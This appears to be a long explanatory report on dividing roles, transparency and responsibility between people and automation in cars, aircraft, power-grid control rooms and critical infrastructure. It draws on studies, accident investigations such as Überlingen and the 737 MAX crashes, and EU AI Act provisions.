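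Participants rated their control and their understanding of the car higher with shared control. These comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so they need confirmation. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high with both designs and did not differ significantly. But one participant felt less responsible when the wheel forced a move or when the automation could have completed the manoeuvre alone.

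These comments show how the driver's and the automation's contributions can be hard to separate. With a recording of both forces, an investigator could see that the driver pushed left while the automation pushed harder to the right. But if both pushed right, the investigator could not tell whether the driver had chosen to go right or had given way to the automation.

The traded version also gave no warnings or takeover requests, and the driver could always see the failures, which the automation could not detect. The experiment is therefore good evidence for shared control when drivers must catch failures without warning, but it is not evidence against a handover with proper warning.

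### Where drivers look while the car steers

Many cars now have partial automation, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of these systems, with 1,482 participants. In the table, a positive number means the outcome was higher with partial automation than with manual driving. As before, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

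| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Doing other tasks, simulators only | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing other tasks, real roads only | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Partial automation therefore did not make driving measurably less demanding on average, but drivers looked away from the road more. The finding about looking away is the firmest, because Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in the studies behind it, but did find signs of bias in those on workload and on tasks other than driving. Only three simulator samples showed that drivers did more of these other tasks, and the studies on real roads did not show a clear increase.

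A driver who looks away more often is more likely to miss a silent failure, and partial automation relies on the driver to notice such failures. Looking away is not always dangerous, since a short glance at a mirror or the dashboard may be useful, and the studies measured attention, not crashes.

### Seeing the hazard and still hitting it

Designers might respond by monitoring drivers' eyes and reminding them to watch the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this at Volvo in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After half an hour of highly reliable automation, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

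The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had seen the hazard but had not understood that they needed to act.

In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) analysed how 76 drivers responded to this kind of event. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel began steering no earlier than the others. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. The participants were Volvo employees, who may trust their company's cars more than other people do, so the crash rate might differ among the public.

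This is a warning for shared control too, because drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention to the road. But resting your hands on a wheel that steers itself is different from having to steer, and Pipkorn did not test whether requiring some steering force would help.

In Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, the roles were clearer because drivers met the same hazard after the automation had been fully responsible for driving. It asked them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have reached the object, and nobody crashed. The request gave drivers extra time and made it clear that they now had to deal with the hazard. Clear roles can therefore improve safety when the automation detects early enough that it needs help.

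### Letting the division of work change

A designer does not have to fix the division of work for a whole journey. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the person and the machine as workload or circumstances change. It needs a trigger, and Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, distinguishes three main kinds. (This is Jessica Johnson, a different author from the Johnsons who wrote about allocating functions and coactive design.)

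| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's state | An eye tracker shows that the driver is looking away | The sensor may misread the person |
| An event | The automation detects a fault | The designer has to anticipate the event |
| Performance | The car drifts towards the edge of the lane | Help comes only after performance drops, and may feel like a reprimand |

*Adaptive automation* describes a driving simulator that used the first kind. The simulator switched automation on and off depending on whether the driver was looking at a monitor, with a filter of 1.5 or 4.5 seconds so that blinks and short gaps in the data would not trigger a change. The eye tracker sometimes lost track of the driver's eyes, and the simulated road had no other traffic. Such a trigger would also have missed the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking at the hazard.

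In an adaptive system, the machine starts a change of roles, while in an adaptable system the person does, as when Miller's operator delegates a mission to a drone. In a mixed-initiative system, either can propose or make a change. Letting the machine decide gives a busy person one less decision to make, but the person may not notice that the roles have changed.

If a driver thinks the automation is still steering after it has returned control, nobody is steering. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, an experimenter asked a Tesla driver to switch Autopilot back on, and the driver replied that it had seemed to be on already. Drivers can make this kind of mistake even when they change the mode themselves, so automatic changes need an especially clear signal.

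Johnson combined 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable systems with fixed automation or manual control. On average, task performance improved by about 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). Workload fell by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75), and trust rose by about 0.40. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, and triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent.

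These averages are encouraging but hard to rely on. Johnson gives only approximate values and does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot check the calculation. "Safety" mostly refers to people's awareness and their responses to failures in laboratory tests. The comparison also groups fixed automation with manual control, so a gain may partly reflect the benefit of having any automation at all. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

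Johnson recommends that an adaptive system show its current mode and the reason for each change, and let the person override it quickly. Without that information, people could be unsure of their duties even if the automation manages workload well.

### Choosing a design for the aim

Shared control suits a driver who has to catch failures that the automation cannot predict. It lets the driver feel what the automation is about to do and respond quickly, but it makes their roles less clear. An organisation that chooses it should assign the driver's duties in advance and record the steering forces from both the driver and the automation, because the car's movement alone will not show how much each contributed.

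Traded control gives the clearest roles. It can also be safer when the automation performs better than people, as in emergency braking, or can detect its limits early. Adaptive automation is most useful when workload varies a lot, but only if people can easily see who is doing what.

The weakest arrangement is one in which the automation steers reliably by itself but the driver is responsible for noticing its failures. This gives the driver a clear duty, but the Volvo experiments show that even drivers who are looking at the road may not fulfil it.

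### How much warning does a driver need?

Traded control works only if drivers have enough time to take over. No single study establishes how much time they need. In Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues' *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, every participant switched off the automation within 10 seconds of a request. Pipkorn's thesis reports that for up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers watched the road less than in manual driving. According to Claims Journal (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers in a simulator took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

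| Time after the request | What it represents | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Every driver in real traffic had switched off the automation | 167 m | 333 m |
| 15 seconds | Reduced attention to the road had lasted up to this point | 250 m | 500 m |
| 25.7 seconds | The slowest simulator driver had taken over | 428 m | 857 m |

Drivers in the simulator had no reason to hurry, so the longest time does not show what they could do in an emergency. Still, a designer can reasonably allow 30 seconds for a planned handover, such as before a motorway exit. For an unplanned one, 15 seconds is a better target than 10, because switching off the automation is only part of taking over. De Winter and colleagues report that a Mercedes-Benz system gives 10 seconds' warning, but the system works only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h.

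At motorway speed, a car may not detect a stationary obstacle 500 metres away. The automation must therefore handle sudden hazards itself, and it should hand over only for limits that it can recognise early. A safe handover could follow these steps:

1. The car gives a clear visual and audible request while it continues to drive.
2. The driver looks up, checks the traffic, and gets their hands and feet ready.
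3. The driver takes control with a deliberate action, such as pressing a button while holding the wheel.
4. The car confirms that the driver now has control, and keeps emergency braking available.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car comes to a safe stop.

The deliberate action matters because a sensitive steering wheel could otherwise trigger a handover when the driver only brushes against it. The car should also check where the driver is looking before it gives up control, since a driver with a hand on the wheel may not have seen the traffic.

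A handover can also include a period of shared control. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) proposes transferring steering authority gradually, at a rate that depends on how well the driver is steering. In simulations, this kept the car more stable and closer to its path than conventional transitions, but the researchers had not yet tested it with human drivers. For a few seconds during a gradual transfer, it is also unclear again who is in charge. The manufacturer could resolve this by remaining responsible for the steering until the car confirms that the transfer is complete.

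## What makes a balance acceptable in a given setting

The setting determines how much safety, transparency and role clarity is enough. Fifteen seconds' warning may be enough for a driver to take back the steering on a clear road. A power-grid operator usually needs minutes to choose a remedy for an overloaded line, and some electrical faults require a response before anyone could read a warning.

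### Six features that change the requirements

The acceptable balance depends partly on whether a person has time to understand a decision before it must be made. If the decision can wait ten minutes and a person needs three to understand it, a designer can require approval and show the automation's reasons. If the decision must come within half a second, the automation has to meet a higher safety standard because it must be safe without human help. As with collision avoidance, people then need transparency during testing and later review rather than during the event. Responsibility shifts from the person on duty to the people who chose the settings.

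Severe harm calls for a lower failure rate, whoever makes the decision. Reversibility has more effect on roles, because someone who can only correct a decision afterwards is no protection against permanent harm. As a rough test, a check before each action is worthwhile if

p × c × h > k

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the checker notices, h is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, checkers notice 70 per cent of the wrong ones, and each check costs £5. If a wrong action does £100,000 of permanent damage, checking saves an average of £70 per action. If staff can put the mistake right for £500, checking saves only 35p, so it is better to let the automation act and correct it later.

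A warehouse robot can stop and wait for help, so its supervisor doesn't need to follow its reasoning from moment to moment. A power grid has to match generation to consumption continuously, so it can't pause. When stopping is dangerous, all three aims are harder to meet. The design needs a backup that keeps running, a clear rule about who takes over, and a display that lets that person quickly understand the situation.

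Roles are easier to divide clearly when the automation's operating limits are well understood, because the automation can then hand over control early, as described for cars. The operator then needs to know the limits but not every intermediate step. If the limits are uncertain, the operator has to stay involved and see what evidence the automation is using. Estimates of the failure rate are also less reliable, so a larger safety margin is sensible.

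Experts can use more information than other people. An experienced grid operator may notice from a list of line loadings that a plan is odd, while a layperson would learn little from the same list. Detailed transparency is therefore more valuable when operators are experts, and they can be given a larger role. When users are untrained, the automation has to be safe even if they contribute nothing, and their duties should be few and simple.

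One person may supervise several systems. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, note that people find it harder to stay involved and able to intervene as automation and complexity increase. Suppose each robot in a fleet needs help 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With four robots, at least two need help at once about 1.4 per cent of the time. With twelve, the figure is about 12 per cent, roughly eight times as high. Simultaneous requests for help would be even more common if a storm affected every robot at once. Each system must therefore be able to wait safely, and the supervisor needs to know which system is most urgent more than they need to see each one's reasoning. The employer also has to limit how many systems one person is responsible for.

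### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Safety engineers often start from the harm and work back to a permitted failure rate. Suppose a company decides that a certain explosion may happen at most once in 10,000 years, and that the dangerous pressure behind it builds up once every ten years. The protection may then fail on at most

(1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000

of the occasions when the plant needs it. If an operator responding to an alarm would fail 1 time in 10, an automatic valve behind the operator may fail 1 time in 100. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, so the alarm and the valve should not share a sensor.

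The international standard IEC 61508 groups targets for the rate of dangerous failures into four safety integrity levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million. The highest allows between one in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

A target sets a maximum, but a company may be able to reduce risk well below it at little cost. British law therefore requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that comes from a 1949 court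 case about a coal mine.

For example, suppose an interlock would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 technicians from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would prevent an average of 0.0045 deaths a year. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £9,000 a year. If the interlock costs £12,000 a year, the cost is slightly higher than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it, so the employer should install it. A cost of £500,000 a year would be hard to justify. No fixed ratio defines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the method still requires judgment.

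### Why transparency and roles have no such scale

Failure rates are useful because engineers can count failures, compare very different machines and combine the rates of the parts. They cannot measure transparency this way because it depends on the person as well as the display. A screen that is clear to a grid operator may be opaque to a regulator. The three levels that experimenters use rank how much information people get rather than how much they understand. Designers also cannot add up the transparency of two displays, because one may draw attention away from the other.

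Role clarity is just as hard to measure. Researchers have counted mismatches between authority and responsibility, but one serious mismatch may matter more than five trivial ones. Douer and Meyer quantify a person's share of responsibility, but this measures influence, not clarity. An organisation could ask its staff who should act in each of 100 situations and measure how often they agree, but even 99 per cent agreement would be worrying if they disagreed about who shuts down a reactor.

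A designer can still derive a local requirement for transparency from a safety target. If the automation gives dangerous advice in a proportion f of cases and the operator catches a proportion c of it, the rate of dangerous actions is

f × (1 − c)

If automation gives dangerous advice in 1 case in 1,000 and the target is 1 dangerous action in 100,000, operators have to catch 99 per cent of the bad advice. In the 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students with the more transparent display rejected 73 per cent of wrong advice. At that rate, there would be 27 dangerous actions in 100,000 cases, and the automation would have to improve to about 1 error in 27,000 to meet the target. Professionals might do better than students, but people also check less when errors are rare. A catch rate applies only to one task, display and group of operators, so it has to be tested with them.

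### Four modes of oversight

Guidance on human roles has no numerical scale, so it usually uses categories. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and water services.

| Mode | What the person does | Where they recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Routine tasks, and responses too fast for people |
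| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt or take over | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approves each important action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

Baum and Laux call the role of a person on the loop corrective and that of a person in the loop constitutive. A human in command works at a different level, so an organisation can combine that mode with any of the others. Sharma and Pursiainen expect real systems to switch between modes or use several at once.

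They also match the modes to sectors, mainly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

| Sector | Usual mode | When more is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On or in the loop | In command during large outages |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command in emergencies |
| Water and digital networks | On the loop | In the loop if safety or continuity of service is affected |
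| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic and ethically sensitive decisions |
| Food and farming | On the loop | In the loop if failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh environments | Out of or on the loop | In command for choices about the whole mission |

Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument for this mapping on earlier literature, the EU AI Act and international technical standards, and present no accident data or experiments comparing the modes. The standards give some support to the general idea that people should be able to monitor, interrupt and take over from highly autonomous systems, but they don't establish which mode is right for a particular sector.

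The task seems to matter more than the sector. Most rows have the same pattern, with light supervision of routine work and more human involvement as the stakes rise. The health row covers both delivery robots and robot-assisted surgery, but a robot carrying clean sheets hardly needs approval for each trip. The energy row covers inspection robots for pylons, pipelines and wind farms, so it is little help in designing a control room.

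The mapping is also problematic when high stakes and short deadlines coincide, because it recommends human approval or command in transport emergencies, some of which leave only seconds to act. Sharma and Pursiainen do include response time among their criteria, so a designer should check it first. Their on-the-loop mode relies on a passive supervisor, so it is prone to the out-of-the-loop problem.

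The best-supported recommendation is to fully automate responses that must happen within milliseconds, since no person could act in time. Human approval also makes sense for restoring a service after a failure, when there is time to check and a mistake could do serious harm.

### Advice for a power-grid control room

TenneT operates the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. One of its main problems is congestion, which occurs when more power would flow through a line than it can safely carry. Congestion can start a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, or they can change the connections inside substations to reroute power. Changing connections is much cheaper, but there are too many combinations to examine by hand.

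Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe an AI tool that searches these combinations. Its first version covered nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It develops plans for a whole day in five steps:

1. It uses a fast approximation to calculate the power flows for every permitted arrangement at each time of day.
2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the safety limits, preferring those that can remain in place for a long time.
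3. It looks for the best sequence of arrangements, repeating the search with different weights on line loading and on the amount of switching.
4. It groups similar plans and selects 20 to 30 varied ones.
5. TenneT's usual simulator checks the selected plans with a more accurate calculation.

Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. But operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and a new set of plans every day could overwhelm them. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the simulator tested against each day's forecast. The developers ran the wider search separately and updated the list perhaps once a month, after reviewing new plans with operators. This probably makes the plans somewhat less effective on unusual days, but operators already understand them.

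Operators normally do this analysis the evening before, and they could accept a wait of about an hour. They first see a table comparing the plans. It shows how much switching each plan needs and the highest line loading for each hour, both with everything working and after any one component fails. Operators can then open detailed results for individual lines and a drawing of the exact switches to change. They choose the plan and arrange the switching themselves.

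The operator doesn't need to know how the search found a plan, because the simulator shows what the plan would do. Like the side view of air traffic, the simulator gives the operator evidence about the plan rather than the reasoning behind it. Regulators and developers still need to understand the search, because it determines which plans the operator never sees.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four needed no help. Three operators then used the tool more freely and gave it an average usability score of 91.7 out of 100 and a workload score of 0. Trust among all eight was more moderate, at 69.2.

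These results suggest that trained operators can use the display easily, but the workload and usability scores come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did well in the first test. The test also contained no bad advice, so it doesn't show whether operators would catch an error. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing of the switches because they already knew which ones to change. That saves time when the plan is familiar, but they could miss a change to the plan.

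### From minutes to milliseconds

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the idea of a last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time needed to carry out the action

Suppose an alarm at 14:00 warns that a line will overheat and disconnect automatically at 14:20. If the switching takes 8 minutes, the operator has to decide by 14:12. A 5-minute search for plans leaves 7 minutes to compare them. If the line would disconnect at 14:10 instead, the operator has to decide by 14:02, before the search has finished, and so needs a plan prepared in advance.

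Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, studied how TenneT's operators reason at different timescales. The day before, operators have plenty of time but an uncertain forecast, so they need to explore several possible futures. Within the day, they can prepare a series of plans and have the system warn them if conditions move outside a plan's limits. After a sudden outage, the situation is clear but time is short. In the proposed design, the operator restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes, then chooses a single plan. Koster and colleagues based this on two sessions in the control room and have not reported a test with users.

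If the available time keeps shrinking, the arrangement might change as follows.

| Time to act | Who decides | What the operator must see | Who mainly answers for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | The operator chooses among several plans | Forecasts, line loadings, trade-offs and exact switching | The operator |
| Five minutes | The operator approves one plan | The overloaded line and the effect of the best plans | The operator, if the employer has kept the workload manageable |
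| Thirty seconds | The automation starts a plan that the operator approved earlier | Which plan is running and how to stop it | Whoever approved the plan and its trigger |
| Milliseconds | The automation acts within fixed limits | What happened, once it is over | The engineers and managers who set the limits |

On a 50-hertz grid, one cycle of alternating current takes 20 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds, or ten cycles, just to react to a light, and longer to choose a response. A veto button would therefore give no protection, and the operator could be blamed for failures they had no time to prevent.

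Removing the operator from the decision removes a layer of protection. If operators used to catch nine out of ten dangerous errors, the automation has to make a tenth as many for the overall risk to stay the same. Engineers can add limits that the AI cannot override and keep conventional protection equipment around it. They also need precise logs to reconstruct events that nobody could follow as they happened. The operator's main duty comes afterwards, while the supply is being restored, when there may again be time for a person to approve actions.

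### How the EU AI Act takes context into account

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by purpose. It bans some uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and requires disclosure for certain others, such as chatbots. It sets few specific requirements for most other systems, and general-purpose AI models have separate rules. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, that list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure.

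Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. These requirements are closer to telling operators about the automation's limits than to explaining every decision.

Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. For a fast grid controller, a safe state might mean returning control to conventional equipment, because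 switching the controller off could be dangerous.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the three articles address the double bind of having a duty without the power to fulfil it, but they set no minimum catch rate, response time or number of operators. The Act does not ban full automation. Mussi and colleagues point out that it remains an open question how far human oversight is feasible in such infrastructure.

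*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. GridOptions is a borderline case because its supplier could describe it as a way to use the grid more efficiently, but it also helps prevent overloads that can lead to blackouts. Its classification may depend on whether a bad plan could endanger people despite the simulator and the operator's review.

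The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such cases. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they treat the infrastructure category as narrow, and a system must meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The Commission published this draft before the new definition became law.

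### Which rules apply in late 2026

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change the wording of either article.

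The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems remains, but it has the same delayed start.

A high-risk system already in use when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppliers may also keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A private grid company could therefore keep using an older aid for years, even if it gives operators less information than the law requires of a new one.

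## Aircraft, road vehicles and ships

Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, cars or marine equipment, because the EU regulates their safety under separate transport laws. Those laws, and similar ones elsewhere, involve different compromises. Airline pilots must obey some automated orders without being told the reason, drivers are responsible for steering that the car does, and a ship's officer may spend hours alone with little to do.

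### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet, controlled from a centre in Zurich, and both carried the collision avoidance system TCAS. The official German report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and a later US review, FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, reconstruct the final two minutes.

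| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew of traffic to their right, but the Boeing is on their left |
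| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller misses the message |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Authority in the cockpit was also unclear. The airline's documents named the commander as pilot in command, but the BFU concluded that an instructor in the other seat held that role.

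The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. A colleague had gone to rest, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years, so the controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone from two workstations. A delayed Airbus took up much of the controller's attention. Maintenance had also disabled the visual conflict alert, but the system did not indicate this and the controller did not know. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

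Each crew followed its training. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, while the Boeing's operator taught crews to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and investigators thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller had priority.

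The two aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had given priority to the controller, or if both had given it to TCAS. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided at 34,890 feet. It would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing's crew had stayed level to wait for the controller, and above it if both crews had followed TCAS. Giving TCAS priority is still the better general rule, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft and acts only when other means of separating them have failed.

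### Deciding which order comes first

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan seventeen months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while a DC-10 followed its own TCAS advisory to descend. The 747 dived to pass under the DC-10, seriously injuring nine people on board the 747.

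After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization strengthened its procedures, with effect from November 2003. The UK's current version of the rule, the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and they must report the advisory as soon as their workload allows. The controller must not try to change their flight path after that until they are clear of the conflict.

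A TCAS advisory takes precedence over the controller's instructions, but TCAS does not take over anyone's legal duties. Once an aircraft leaves its cleared path to follow an advisory, or its pilot reports one, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. The controller resumes that responsibility on acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or on giving it a new one. According to the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible throughout for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

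The controller's duty can end before the controller knows it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, and part of the message coincided with a call from the Airbus on another frequency. The BFU recommended developing a data link to send advisories straight to controllers. A clear division of roles therefore depends partly on controllers knowing about advisories. It also depends on crews following them, which was far from universal in the European radar data described earlier.

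### A function the pilots did not know about

Pilots can follow TCAS without an explanation because they know it exists and what to do when it sounds. Crews of the Boeing 737 MAX initially did not know this about MCAS, a function that moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing had added it because larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could act again five seconds after a pilot corrected it.

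In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

Boeing then reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 followed it, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel for moving the tail. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Pilots therefore needed a practical way to overcome the automation as well as information about it.

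The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again. These changes address all three aims, but the redesign does the most for safety because it no longer relies on Boeing's assumption that a startled crew would diagnose a fault within seconds.

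In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Much of the early discussion had been about the airlines' pilots, which is an example of the moral crumple zone.

### Taking control at the last moment

Automation can also save an aircraft by overriding its pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to F-16 fighters in 2014, mainly to protect pilots who lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented. The system works in four steps:

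1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path is about to come too close to the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.
4. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

A simplified calculation shows why the system does not ask for permission. The height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive is roughly

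height = (v²/a)(1 − cos γ) + vt sin γ

where v is its speed, a is the acceleration that bends its path upwards, γ is the dive angle and t is the delay before the recovery starts. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 210 metres if it reacts immediately. Waiting two seconds for approval would add 250 metres. The system would then have to intervene much higher, which would disrupt deliberate low flying, and an unconscious pilot could not approve anything.

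The designers ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would normally have acted, and the pilot can override it. Because it acts so late, it rarely intervenes when pilots don't want it to, so they are less likely to switch it off.

The US Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, it pulled a student out of a dive over Arizona after he lost consciousness. These aircraft would probably have hit the ground without it, so such counts are good evidence of benefit, but they do not include the crashes it failed to prevent. The system cannot help if its map or its estimate of the aircraft's position is badly wrong.

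Regulators are more cautious about software that learns from data. EASA groups AI into systems that assist people, systems that work with them as a team, and systems that act more independently. Its proposed guidance of November 2025 covered only the first two groups. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, since people remain responsible for it.

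### Who does what in a partly automated car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation into six levels. These are best understood as a way of dividing duties rather than ranking the technology's quality.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road | Who acts if the automation cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Driver | Driver |
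| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives within its operating limits | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives within its operating limits | Car | Car |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Car | Car |

Level 2 is the partial automation described earlier. The car may fail to detect a hazard or a situation beyond its limits, so the driver must intervene without being prompted and stays responsible for a task that the car performs.

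The boundary between levels 2 and 3 of driving automation may mean little to drivers. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, called it highly technical and tenuous. They argued that displaying the level would not help, because drivers need to know whether the car can change lanes or manage a roundabout under current conditions. A car may also handle one situation and fail in another that looks almost identical.

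Displays at the time often showed such limits poorly. In two of the cars Carsten and Martens examined, a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when the automation stopped working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as level 2 requires, could easily miss the change. Tesla's more detailed display showed surrounding vehicles and lane markings, but the driver had to work out which hazards were missing. Carsten and Martens thought this display was better suited to building trust than to preparing drivers to intervene, and more appropriate for levels 3 and 4 than for level 2.

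### From the driver's fault to the company's

In a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit a lorry that was crossing the road. Neither the driver nor the automatic emergency brake reacted. Banks, Shaw and Large report in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although it had instructed the driver to keep them there. Banks and colleagues criticised investigations that check each component separately and then blame human error if every component worked as designed, because this approach overlooks how the design and marketing affect the driver.

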